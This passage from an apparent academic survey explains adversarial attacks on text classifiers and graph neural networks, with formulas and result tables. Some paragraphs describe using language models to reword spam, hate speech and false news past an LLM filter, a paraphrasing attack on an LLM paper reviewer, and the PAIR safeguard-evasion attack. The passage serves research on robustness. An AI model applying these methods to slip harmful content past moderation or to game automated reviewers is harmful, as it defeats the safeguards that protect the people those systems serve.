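Alzantot and colleagues used a language model to check that each new word fitted its context, and they capped the share of words that could change. But their attack never compares the meaning of the full original and edited texts, so only the cap protects against many small shifts in meaning.

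### Masked language models

A synonym list gives the same replacements for a word whatever sentence it appears in. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that such a list might suggest "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", because "poor" can also mean short of money. Their attack uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, to suggest words that suit the context.

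A word can suit the context and still have the wrong meaning. If the attacker hides "good" in "the food was good", the model may well predict "bad". BAE therefore also uses a sentence encoder to discard candidates that make the text too different from the original. It can insert words as well as replace them. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", it produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", while TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

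The encoder's similarity scores can also be misleading. BAE's texts with both replacements and insertions scored as more similar to the originals than its texts with replacements alone, but human judges found the texts with both less natural and identified their sentiment less accurately. The similarity scores were probably high because an insertion keeps all the original words, though an added word can still change what a sentence says.

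Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, tried to preserve meaning by leaving the original word in the input. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in, BERT's suggestions tend to stay closer to the original meaning. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so BERT-ATTACK removes antonyms with a dictionary, but only in sentiment tasks. In entailment tasks, an antonym can still turn a statement that follows from the premise into one that contradicts it.

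CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, has three kinds of edit. It can replace a word, insert one (changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend"), or merge two neighbouring words into one (changing "New York" to "York"). At each position it considers only words z that pass two thresholds:

$$p(z \mid \text{context}) > k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{sim}(x, x_z) > \ell$$

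Here x_z is the original text with only that edit. Among the words that pass, CLARE picks the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. It then applies the best edits one after another until the predicted label changes, with at most one edit per position.

Replacements, insertions and merges can together turn any text into any other, so the realism of CLARE's edits depends on the two thresholds and a limit on the number of edits. Only the similarity threshold could stop it from inserting "not". The published procedure also checks each edit separately against the original and doesn't check the combined result, so several acceptable edits could together produce an unacceptable text.

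Li and colleagues compared CLARE with the other attacks on Yelp reviews, using automatic measures of quality. One was perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. These are the averages for successful attacks:

| Text | Words changed | Perplexity | Grammatical errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | – | 51.5 | – |
| TextFooler | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 |
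| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 |
| CLARE | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 |

The masked-model attacks did much better than TextFooler on both perplexity and grammar. Adding a language-model filter to TextFooler nearly halved its perplexity but barely changed its grammar. The lower perplexity is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the model that measured perplexity were both small GPT-2 models.

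### Misspellings and paraphrases

Misspelling attacks aim to keep the text readable, but not correctly spelled. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) allow the attacker to swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker may change only the inner letters of a word, and may not change stop words or words with fewer than four letters. Pruthi and colleagues base these limits on psychological studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stayed in place.

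A classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats "beuatiful" as an unknown word and loses a strong sign that a review is positive. Models that read letters or parts of words can still use some of the misspelled word, but Pruthi and colleagues found them more vulnerable. An attacker has more options against these models because each misspelling gives them a different input, while a word-based model treats most misspellings as the same unknown word.

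Pruthi and colleagues' rules prevent changing "not" to "now", because the word is too short and the edit affects its last letter, but they allow dropping the "r" from "friend" to make "fiend". Misspellings are fairly easy to notice, but that isn't always a problem for the attacker. Spammers have long misspelled words on purpose to get past filters, and they only need recipients to understand the message. But if a person can easily correct a misspelling, a program often can too. One adversarial edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and placing a word-recognition model in front of it brought accuracy back to 75%.

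Paraphrase attacks instead rewrite the whole sentence without constraining its overlap with the original. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a model to paraphrase a sentence using a given grammatical structure. The model can make edits that synonym swaps cannot, such as reordering clauses, but its output is not guaranteed to keep the original meaning.

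The attacks can be compared by where they apply their checks:

| Attack | Checks on each edit | Limits on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Close in counter-fitted vectors, same part of speech | Encoder similarity |
| Genetic search | Close in counter-fitted vectors, among the four of eight candidates that best fit the context | At most 20% of words changed in reviews, 25% in entailment |
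| BERT-Attack | Among BERT's top suggestions, no antonyms in sentiment tasks | Share of words changed, encoder similarity |
| BAE | Among BERT's top 50 suggestions, same part of speech for replacements | Encoder similarity of at least 0.8 |
| CLARE | Likely in context, encoder similarity for that edit alone | Number of edits |
| Misspellings | Inner letters only, no short words or stop words | Usually one or two edits |
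| Paraphrase | None | Depends on the paraphrasing model |

### Constraints written as instructions

Large language models let attackers state the constraints in plain words. An attacker can ask one model to rewrite a text while keeping its meaning, then use a second model to check whether the rewrite succeeded. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used this method to try to get spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news statements past a language model acting as a filter.

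In their method, one model rewrites the text and another scores how similar the result is to the original. If the score is too low, or the filter still catches the text, the attacking system receives that feedback and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The method replaces the word vectors, part-of-speech checks and synonym lists of earlier attacks, and lets the attacker restructure sentences as well as swap words.

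The attacker still has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on the scoring model. Sultana and colleagues required a score of 7 from GPT-4o but only 6 from Llama-3-70B. Llama's scores were closer to a yes-or-no answer, with 1 or 2 for texts it classed as different, 6 or more for texts it classed as similar, and nothing in between.

Llama also made the more serious mistake of giving high similarity scores to many rewritten messages that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. If a spam message has lost the part that made it spam, a filter may be right to let it through. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the checker instead. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more reliable, but any such checker needs to be tested against human judgement.

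Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, combined an instruction with numerical limits. The attack rewords the abstract of a research paper to get a better score from an automated reviewer. The instruction tells the attacking model to preserve the original meaning, and the attack then discards any version that fails either of two tests:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, x') \ge 0.85 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x') \le 1.2 \cdot \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

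BERTScore measures similarity by comparing BERT's vectors for the words in the two texts, and PPL stands for perplexity. Setting the perplexity limit relative to the original makes sense because some abstracts are full of technical terms and were hard to predict even before editing.

Three doctoral students then rated a sample of 64 abstracts for meaning and naturalness, on scales from 0 to 2. For comparison, they also rated ordinary paraphrases and the output of PAIR, an attack designed to get past a model's safeguards, which has no rule about keeping the meaning. Averaged over the three students, the ratings were:

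| Method | Same meaning | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko's attack | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| PAIR | 0.57 | 1.47 |

PAIR's abstracts read fairly naturally but often meant something different, so a check on fluency alone would have missed the problem. Kaneko's attack preserved meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrasing did, which suggests that optimising for a higher score did little more to change the meaning. Both methods still changed it sometimes. On a scale where 1 means a partly different meaning and 2 means exactly the same meaning, an average of 1.73 implies that between 13% and 27% of the ratings recorded some change. Such a change might not matter in a film review, but in an abstract it could alter what the paper claims to have found.

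## The view that an edited graph must keep the original's statistics

On this view, an edit to a graph is realistic only if the graph's statistics stay close to the original's. Nobody can check a large graph by eye, but a defender can compute its statistics and look for changes. Zügner and colleagues proposed this requirement in 2018 because they thought an edit budget might not be enough. Some targets are misclassified only after many edits, and a budget that allows that many could also allow graphs that look nothing like real ones.

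Their attack, Nettack, therefore applies two tests in addition to the budget. The degree test compares how many links the nodes have before and after the attack, and the word test checks whether each added word fits the paper. For a graph G and its edited version G′, the perturbation set is:

$$\mathcal{B}(G) = \{\,G' : \text{at most } \Delta \text{ edits},\ \ \Lambda(G, G') < 0.004,\ \ \text{every added word passes the word test}\,\}$$

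Λ measures how far the two sets of degrees differ.

### How Nettack chooses its edits

Nettack tries to make a GNN misclassify one target node, even if the defender retrains the model on the edited graph. Retraining a model for every candidate edit would take far too long, so Nettack uses a simpler surrogate. It removes the ReLU step from a two-layer GCN, which lets the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W:

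$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^2 X W\big)$$

The attacker trains W once on the original graph and then keeps it fixed. Softmax doesn't change which class scores highest, so Nettack ignores it and works with the scores directly. For a target v with current class y, it tries to maximise the gap between the best wrong class and y:

$$L_s = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vy}$$

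The surrogate misclassifies the target when this number is positive. In each round, Nettack lists every edge or word change the attacker may make that passes the tests. It computes L_s for each, makes the change with the highest value, and repeats until the budget runs out.

The five-paper graph, with citations a–b, b–c and d–e, shows one round of this. Suppose the attacker targets c, a paper on neural networks, and can change only c's links and words. The graph is too small for the degree test, so the example leaves out both tests.

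| Edit | L_s after the edit |
|---|---|
| None | −0.34 |
| Delete "gene" from c | −0.76 |
| Add a–c | −0.33 |
| Delete b–c | 0.00 |
| Delete "neuron" from c | 0.08 |
| Add c–d or c–e | 0.14 |

Deleting "neuron" would change the prediction, but linking c to a genetics paper changes the scores more, so Nettack adds the link.

Nettack can afford to try every candidate because it doesn't recompute Â² each time. The entry for two different nodes u and v is:

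$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{d_u} + \frac{a_{uv}}{d_v} + \sum_{k \neq u,v} \frac{a_{uk}\,a_{kv}}{d_k}\right)$$

Here a is an entry of the adjacency matrix, and d counts a node's links, including its self-link. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes only a_mn, d_m and d_n. At most two terms of the sum change, so Nettack subtracts their old values and adds the new ones, which takes the same time on a graph of any size. For example, adding c–d raises d_c from 2 to 3, and b's weight in c's score falls from 0.34 to 0.22. Only nodes within two links of the target have any weight, which limits how many entries Nettack must update.

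Word changes are even simpler because the scores are linear in X. Deleting "neuron" from c raises L_s by 0.42, c's weight in its own score, from −0.34 to 0.08.

These calculations give the exact change in the surrogate's loss, whereas a gradient gives only an estimate, and flipping an edge is too large a step for the estimate to be reliable. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients sometimes had the wrong sign. In their tests, the budget was the target's number of links plus two, and they retrained the model after each attack. These are the shares of targets that a GCN still classified correctly:

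| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient attack | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, editing only five of the target's neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The budget was generous, since it always allowed more edits than the target had links. But attacks that edited the target directly still did a lot of damage when the attacker knew only the tenth of the graph nearest to the target.

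### The degree test

In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a few nodes have many. A common model for this is a power law, in which the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^−α. A larger α means highly connected nodes are rarer. The degree test fits one power law to the original graph's degrees and another to the edited graph's, then checks whether a single power law would fit both almost as well.

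Fitting takes two steps. For the n nodes with at least d_min links, the attacker estimates α as:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

The attacker then computes the log-likelihood, which is higher when the power law fits the degrees better. The standard formula, as given by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, is equivalent to:

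$$\ell = n \log(\alpha - 1) + n(\alpha - 1)\log d_{\min} - \alpha \sum_i \log d_i$$

Zügner and colleagues print a different formula, with a plus sign before the last term. That must be a mistake, because the likelihood would then keep rising as α rises and no value of α would fit best. The same error appears in the paper they took the test from, Bessi's *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (2015), which has the right sign in the product of probabilities but the wrong one after taking the logarithm. Both papers also write α where the standard formula has α − 1, although they estimate α in the standard way. These errors don't invalidate the idea behind the test, but if an implementation repeats them, the limit of 0.004 no longer has its intended meaning.

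The test statistic compares the two separate fits with one fit to all the degrees pooled together:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(\text{original}) + \ell(\text{edited}) - \ell(\text{pooled})\big]$$

If the two sets of degrees were independent samples from the same power law, Λ would follow the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is the probability of a Λ at least as large as the observed one when both samples come from the same power law. Statisticians usually conclude that two samples differ when the p-value is below 0.05, a cutoff that wrongly flags one in twenty pairs that come from the same power law.

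Zügner and colleagues argued that someone looking for tampering would worry more about the opposite error, failing to flag a graph that an attacker has edited. They couldn't calculate how often this would happen, but a test that flags more graphs generally misses fewer edited ones. They therefore set the critical p-value at 0.95, which corresponds to a Λ of about 0.004. At that level, the test would flag 95% of pairs that came from the same power law. In one of Bessi's examples, two samples of 100,000 numbers from the same power law matched very closely, with a Λ of 0.0065, but would still fail this test.

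But an edited graph isn't an independent sample. It is a copy of the original with a few changes, so Λ starts at zero, whereas for two independent samples it is typically about 0.45. With the standard formula and the same number of nodes in both graphs, Λ is approximately:

$$\Lambda \approx \frac{(\alpha - 1)^2}{2n}\Big(\sum_i \log d'_i - \sum_i \log d_i\Big)^2$$

Suppose the test covers 2,000 papers, α is 2.5, and the target has three links. Nettack's budget is then five edits. If the attacker uses all five to link the target to other papers that have three links each, the sum of the log-degrees rises by 2.42 and Λ is 0.0033. All five edits pass, although five of the target's eight links are now fake. A sixth link of this kind would fail, but the attacker could get it to pass by deleting a link elsewhere.

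Λ depends only on the number of nodes and the sum of their log-degrees, so the test covers little of the degree distribution. A node with two links and a node with eight contribute the same total as two nodes with four links each, so the attacker could replace one pair with the other throughout the graph without changing Λ. The same simple formula makes the test fast, because after each edge flip Nettack can compute the new Λ by updating the sum for two nodes, again in constant time.

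The test also doesn't check whether the graph follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues warn that fitting a power law always produces a value of α but doesn't show whether the model is wrong. They found that the node degrees of some Internet networks look like a power law, though other distributions may fit them better. They also found that the shortcut for estimating α is accurate to within 1% only when d_min is at least about six, which is more links than most papers in these citation graphs have. Much of that error should cancel when both graphs are nearly the same, but the test still checks only one number from a rough model.

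### The word test

Zügner and colleagues' word test uses a graph that links any two words appearing together in at least one paper. They rejected comparing how often each word appears before and after the attack, because those counts would hardly change even if the attack put together two words that had never appeared in the same paper, which a defender could easily notice.

Imagine starting at a random word in the paper and following one random link in this word graph. The test gives a new word i a score equal to the probability of arriving at it:

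$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

S_u is the set of words originally in paper u, E_ij is 1 if words i and j appear together somewhere, and d_j is the number of words that appear with word j. The new word must score more than half the highest possible score, which a word would get if it appeared somewhere with each word in S_u.

Suppose a paper has two words. "Network" appears with four other words, and "synapse" appears with two. The highest possible score is ½(¼ + ½) = 0.375, so the threshold is 0.1875.

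| New word appears with | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "network" only | ½ × ¼ = 0.125 | Refused |
| "synapse" only | ½ × ½ = 0.25 | Allowed |
| Both | 0.375 | Allowed |

"Synapse" counts for more because it is more specific. A common word such as "method" appears with almost everything, so sharing it is weak evidence that a new word belongs. The attacker can delete any word, because a deletion can't create a new combination.

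The test changes which words Nettack adds. Without the test, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which no paper in that class contained. With it, they included "probabilistic", "probability" and "Bayesian", which appeared in 25, 38 and 28 papers in the class. The results are less convincing for papers on probabilistic models. The test removed "chemical" from the list but still allowed "reported", which only one paper in the class contained.

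The rule has two weaknesses. It treats words that appeared together in one paper the same as words that appeared together in hundreds. It also compares each new word only with the paper's original words, not with other words the attacker has added, so an attacker could add two words that had never appeared together, which the rule was meant to prevent. However, comparing only with the original words means the list of allowed words doesn't change during the attack, so Nettack can work out the full list before it begins.

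### Homophily as a constraint

The degree test does not cover node features, and this omission matters most when the attacker adds nodes. An attacker can give each new node an ordinary number of links, which hardly affects the degree distribution, and then choose its features freely. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, showed that such nodes tend to have features very different from those of their neighbours.

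They start from an ordinary attack that links a target u to some other node v. Someone who can only add nodes can produce the same effect with a new node w that has links to both. In a linear GNN with one layer, w needs these features:

$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v}}\;X_v$$

The 3 is w's two links plus its self-link, and d_v is the number of v's links after the ordinary attack, including its self-link. If d_v is 12, w needs features only half as large as v's, so the attacker can make them larger and do more damage. Each further step pushes w's features away from those that support the target's correct class. Chen and colleagues proved, under the simplifying assumptions of a linear model and features that encode the label perfectly, that the similarity between w and the target never rises during this process.

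That makes the new nodes easy to remove. A defence can delete every link between nodes whose similarity is below a cutoff. In a graph where real neighbours resemble each other, even a cutoff of zero could remove the malicious links and leave the real ones. GNNGuard works on this principle. On Cora, the best defence of this kind was 85.7% accurate before an attack and 83.4% accurate under TDGIA, a leading injection attack at the time.

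Chen and colleagues concluded that a realistic attack should preserve homophily. They score each node by the cosine similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

In principle, the distribution of these scores should stay within some distance of the original. Imposing this as a strict rule didn't work, because an attack that optimises features freely breaks it so badly that the rule removes every link the attacker added. They instead added a term to the attack's objective. The attacker minimises:

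$$L_{\text{atk}}(G') - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{new}}} h_u$$

L_atk falls as the model's answers get worse, and V_new is the set of added nodes. The second term rewards added nodes that resemble their neighbours, and λ sets the weight of this term. When λ is zero, the attack is the same as before.

The table gives accuracy on Cora under five attacks, which differ mainly in how they choose the new nodes' links. RobustGCN is a defence that doesn't delete links. The last two columns are averages over all the models compared.

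| Attack | Best homophily defence | With added term | RobustGCN | With added term | All models | With added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| MetaGIA | 83.6% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 69.8% | 60.6% | 58.5% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 66.9% | 65.2% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 67.0% | 70.3% | 61.1% | 58.1% |

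The added term makes the attacks much stronger against defences that rely on homophily. Under all five attacks, these defences were less accurate than a model that ignores links altogether, which was 61.8% accurate. But the term made three of the five attacks weaker against RobustGCN, and it lowered the average accuracy over all models by only two to six points. Some defences also remained accurate. The best model that combined several protections, such as adversarial training and normalisation, was 79.5% accurate under TDGIA with the added term.

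These results don't show that the attacks became unnoticeable in general. Chen and colleagues treat evading homophily defences as roughly equivalent to preserving homophily, so their constraint works much like the adaptive attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed for particular defences. The added term also has no upper limit, so it rewards new nodes for resembling their neighbours as closely as possible, even if real nodes resemble theirs much less. A defender who compared the whole distribution of homophily could notice that too.

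Similar features also don't guarantee the same label. In the five-paper graph, c contains both "neuron" and "gene", and its only neighbour contains just "neuron", so c scores 0.71. Adding the harmful link c–d gives c a neighbour with "gene" and raises its similarity score to 1, even though the link joins papers on different topics. In Chameleon, the real graph of Wikipedia pages, Chen and colleagues report an average similarity score of 0.62, but a score of only 0.26 on a separate measure of how often neighbours share a label.

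*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the added term because it weakens attacks on undefended models. Its attack gives each new node a copy of its victim's features, then changes at most K of them, using the target model's outputs to decide which. If the victim has 20 words and the attacker swaps four of them for others, the similarity between the two nodes is still 16/20 = 0.8. The attack also links the new node to some of the victim's neighbours, which probably resemble the victim and therefore the copy. This keeps the new node similar to the nodes around it, so the objective doesn't have to trade similarity against damage. But a near-duplicate of an existing paper could look suspicious, and a check for homophily wouldn't catch it.

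### Rewiring that keeps every degree

A stricter alternative to testing degrees statistically is to keep them exactly the same. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Blackknife*, do this for the nodes under attack by pairing every deleted link with an added one. Their graphs have several kinds of node and link, such as films with links to actors and directors, and both links in a pair must be of the same kind:

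$$|\text{deleted links of type } r| = |\text{added links of type } r| \quad \text{for every } r$$

A film that loses an actor must gain another, so its number of actors doesn't change. With three pairs of removals and additions, the attacker could replace a film's director and two of its three actors, and the film would still have one director and three actors.

Blackknife chooses the pairs with projected gradient descent on a surrogate model, much like the attack by Xu and colleagues. The attacker knows each target's direct links and correct label but never queries the real model. Two extra terms in the objective make the changes harder to detect. One penalises an added link if its endpoints are less similar than those of the links it replaces. The other rewards edits that are labelled clean by a classifier trained to tell edited neighbourhoods from clean ones.

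Gao and colleagues tested the attack on graphs of papers (ACM), authors (DBLP) and films (IMDB). With three pairs of edits, these were the success rates against HGT, a transformer for graphs of this kind:

| Defence | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| Deleting added links between dissimilar nodes | 83% | 68% | 54% |
| Separate detector of edited neighbourhoods | 65% | 51% | 45% |

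The detector reduced the success rate by about 18 to 20 percentage points on each graph, even though every target had as many links as before, so the edits must have left other traces. Choosing pairs at random did worse than Blackknife by 53 points on ACM, 28 on DBLP and 24 on IMDB. Random rewiring still succeeded very roughly 30% to 40% of the time, so replacing links can be harmful even without optimisation.

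The guarantee covers only the targets. When a film swaps one actor for another, the first actor loses a link and the second gains one, so the degrees of other nodes can change. An attacker can avoid even this by swapping the endpoints of two links:

$$u\text{–}v,\ \ x\text{–}y \quad\longrightarrow\quad u\text{–}y,\ \ x\text{–}v$$

Each of the four nodes loses one link and gains one, so every degree stays the same and Λ is zero. But enough of these swaps can turn a graph into any other graph with the same degrees. If an attacker kept swapping random pairs of links in Cora, the links would soon have little to do with topic. If the seven topics were equal in size, only about one link in seven would join papers on the same topic, whereas most links in the real graph do.

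A single swap is enough to change the prediction in the five-paper graph. Replacing b–c and d–e with c–d and b–e has these effects:

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Links of a, b, c, d and e | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Links between papers on the same topic | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average similarity score h | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| GCN's probability of "neural networks" for c | 0.58 | 0.38 |

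Chen and colleagues make the same objection with a different example. An attacker who shuffles the features among the nodes but leaves every link in place can completely change what the graph means without changing any statistic computed from the links alone.

A homophily check could detect both kinds of scrambling, because it compares features across links. But in the five-paper graph, it would detect the swap only through the other papers' scores. The average falls mainly because e, a genetics paper, is now linked only to a paper on neural networks. The target, c, scores 0.71 both before and after the swap, because it contains both words and its old and new neighbours each contain only one.

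## The view that an edited graph must keep its correct label

An attacker can cut a paper off from all the other papers on its topic without changing any node's degree. Gosch and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an edit is adversarial only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. On this view, edit budgets, degree tests and homophily scores are indirect ways of guessing whether the label is still correct.

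A person can check whether an edited image keeps its correct label by looking at it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that altered the class that human labellers assigned but not the class that the models predicted. Some of those models had been proven to keep their predictions under such changes. Nobody can check a large graph by looking at it, so Gosch and colleagues instead use a reference classifier g, whose output they take as the correct label before and after an edit. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, had defined adversarial edits in a similar way, mainly for images.

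Let f be the model under attack, G the original graph, G′ the edited one and v the target node. An adversarial example must satisfy:

$$f(G)_v = g(G)_v = g(G')_v \neq f(G')_v$$

The model was right at first, the correct label has stayed the same, and the model's answer has changed. The opposite failure is over-robustness, which means keeping the old answer after the correct label has changed:

$$f(G')_v = f(G)_v = g(G)_v \neq g(G')_v$$

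When the model starts out right and there are only two classes, every edit falls into one of four cases:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | Right | Adversarial example |
| Correct label changes | Over-robust example | Right |

An ordinary attack success rate ignores the difference between the rows because it counts every changed answer as a successful attack, even if the new answer is correct. This matters for a model that gives every node the same label. Such a model has no adversarial examples, since no edit can change its answer, but it is over-robust wherever an edit changes the correct label.

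### A random graph with a known best answer

These definitions need a trustworthy g. Gosch and colleagues get one by generating artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which adds one node at a time:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the node's class.
2. Draw its features from a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on the mean for that class. The two means lie K standard deviations apart.
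3. Link it to each earlier node with probability p if the two share a class, and with probability q if they don't.

When p is larger than q, the graph is homophilous. Anyone who knows these probabilities can compute which class is more likely for a new node, given its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier always picks the more likely class, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Gosch and colleagues use it as g, so they count the correct label as changed when an edit changes which class is more likely.

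The calculation is short because each feature and each link contributes separately. For two classes of equal size, the log-odds that a node belongs to its own class rather than the other are:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{own class})}{P(\text{other class})} = K t + (s - c)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

Here s is the number of links to the node's own class, and c is the number to the other class. The features enter through t, their distance from the midpoint between the two means towards the node's own class, measured in standard deviations.

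Gosch and colleagues set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15%, so that a graph of 1,000 nodes has about as many links of each kind per node as Cora. With these values, the logarithm on the right is 1.44, and each link to a class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 4.2. A node with three links, all to its own class, and features that favour neither class starts with log-odds of 4.32. Adding one link to the other class lowers them to 2.88, a second to 1.44, and a third to zero, where the two classes are equally likely. A fourth makes the other class about 4.2 times as likely as the node's own.

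Deleting a link to the node's own class has the same effect as adding one to the other class. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other edge edits change the Bayes classifier's answer faster. The number needed depends on the features and on the links the node already has. If the features sit exactly at the mean for the node's class, the formula gives these numbers of added links:

| Links at the start | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
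|---|---|---|---|
| Three to its own class | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Two to its own class, one to the other | 2 | 5 | 10 |

### Label changes within ordinary budgets

For each value of K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They then linked each test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, and checked whether the Bayes classifier's answer had changed. The last four columns give the share of nodes for which it had:

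| K | Best accuracy from features alone | Best accuracy with links | One edit | Three edits | As many edits as links | Two more edits than links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 38.2% | 49.1% | 92.9% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

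The last column shows the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack. That budget is enough to change the correct label of most nodes, unless the features alone nearly determine the label.

The figures give the share of nodes for which at least one graph within the budget has a different correct label, and the edits all push in the most harmful direction. They don't mean that most edits within the budget change the label. But real attacks push in much the same direction. Using its whole budget, Nettack changed the correct label of 89.8% of nodes at K = 1.5.

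Turning Nettack's degree test on or off made almost no difference to the over-robustness that Gosch and colleagues measured. They used a second kind of artificial graph for this comparison, because a CSBM doesn't produce the power law that the test assumes. In this second kind, new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Homophily scores can also miss a label change, because nodes of different classes can have similar features.

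### Over-robust models

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edits a model's answer survives, and then how many it survives before the correct label changes. They divide both counts by the node's number of links and average them over all nodes. Over-robustness is the share of the first average that the second doesn't account for:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

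Suppose the budget allows three added links, and the second changes a node's correct label. If the model's prediction stays the same through all three, two-thirds of its apparent robustness on that node is over-robustness, because only the first link preserved the label.

They tested six GNNs and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores links. They also tested each of them in combination with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links by repeating one step:

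$$F \leftarrow \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F + (1-\alpha)\, Y$$

Each row of F holds a node's current class scores, and each row of Y holds its known label. D contains each node's number of links, and α sets how much weight the neighbours get. If a node has no known label, the combined method fills its row of Y with the model's predicted probabilities.

The table gives over-robustness at K = 0.5, with as many edits as the target has links. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own, so the edits are unlikely to change a GNN's prediction.

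| Model | Weak attack | With label propagation | Nettack | With label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 20.9% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| SGC | 29.6% | 18.2% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| APPNP | 30.1% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| GATv2 | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.4% | 6.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| MLP | 35.6% | 14.8% | 26.4% | 6.9% |

The MLP's predictions don't depend on links, so its over-robustness of 35.6% is the maximum possible for any model under the weak attack. All six GNNs come close to this maximum.

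The result depends heavily on the attack. A strong attack often finds edits that fool the model before the correct label changes, which leaves little room for over-robustness. Under GR-BCD, a greedy attack that uses the model's own gradients, the GCN's over-robustness was 7.6% at K = 0.5 and only 1.4% at K = 1.5. The same GCN can therefore be fragile against some edits and over-robust against others. Gosch and colleagues found that strong attacks ranked models in much the same order whether or not the measure accounted for label changes. Rankings under weak attacks could be badly misleading. When the attack added random links to the other class, label propagation on its own looked like the least robust method, but after correcting for label changes, it was the most robust at K = 0.5 and below.

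Part of the over-robustness probably arises because the Bayes classifier uses the labels of the target's neighbours, whereas a GNN uses only their features when it makes a prediction. If a new neighbour belongs to the other class but has features typical of the target's own class, those features give the GNN little basis for changing its prediction. Label propagation supplies the missing labels, and at K = 0.5 it also raised the GCN's accuracy on unedited graphs from 71.5% to 86.1%.

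### Robustness and accuracy

Researchers working on images had reported that making a model more robust makes it less accurate. Suggala and colleagues attributed this tradeoff to an inexact definition of an adversarial edit. If an edit changes the correct label but predictions are still scored against the old one, even the best possible classifier is penalised.

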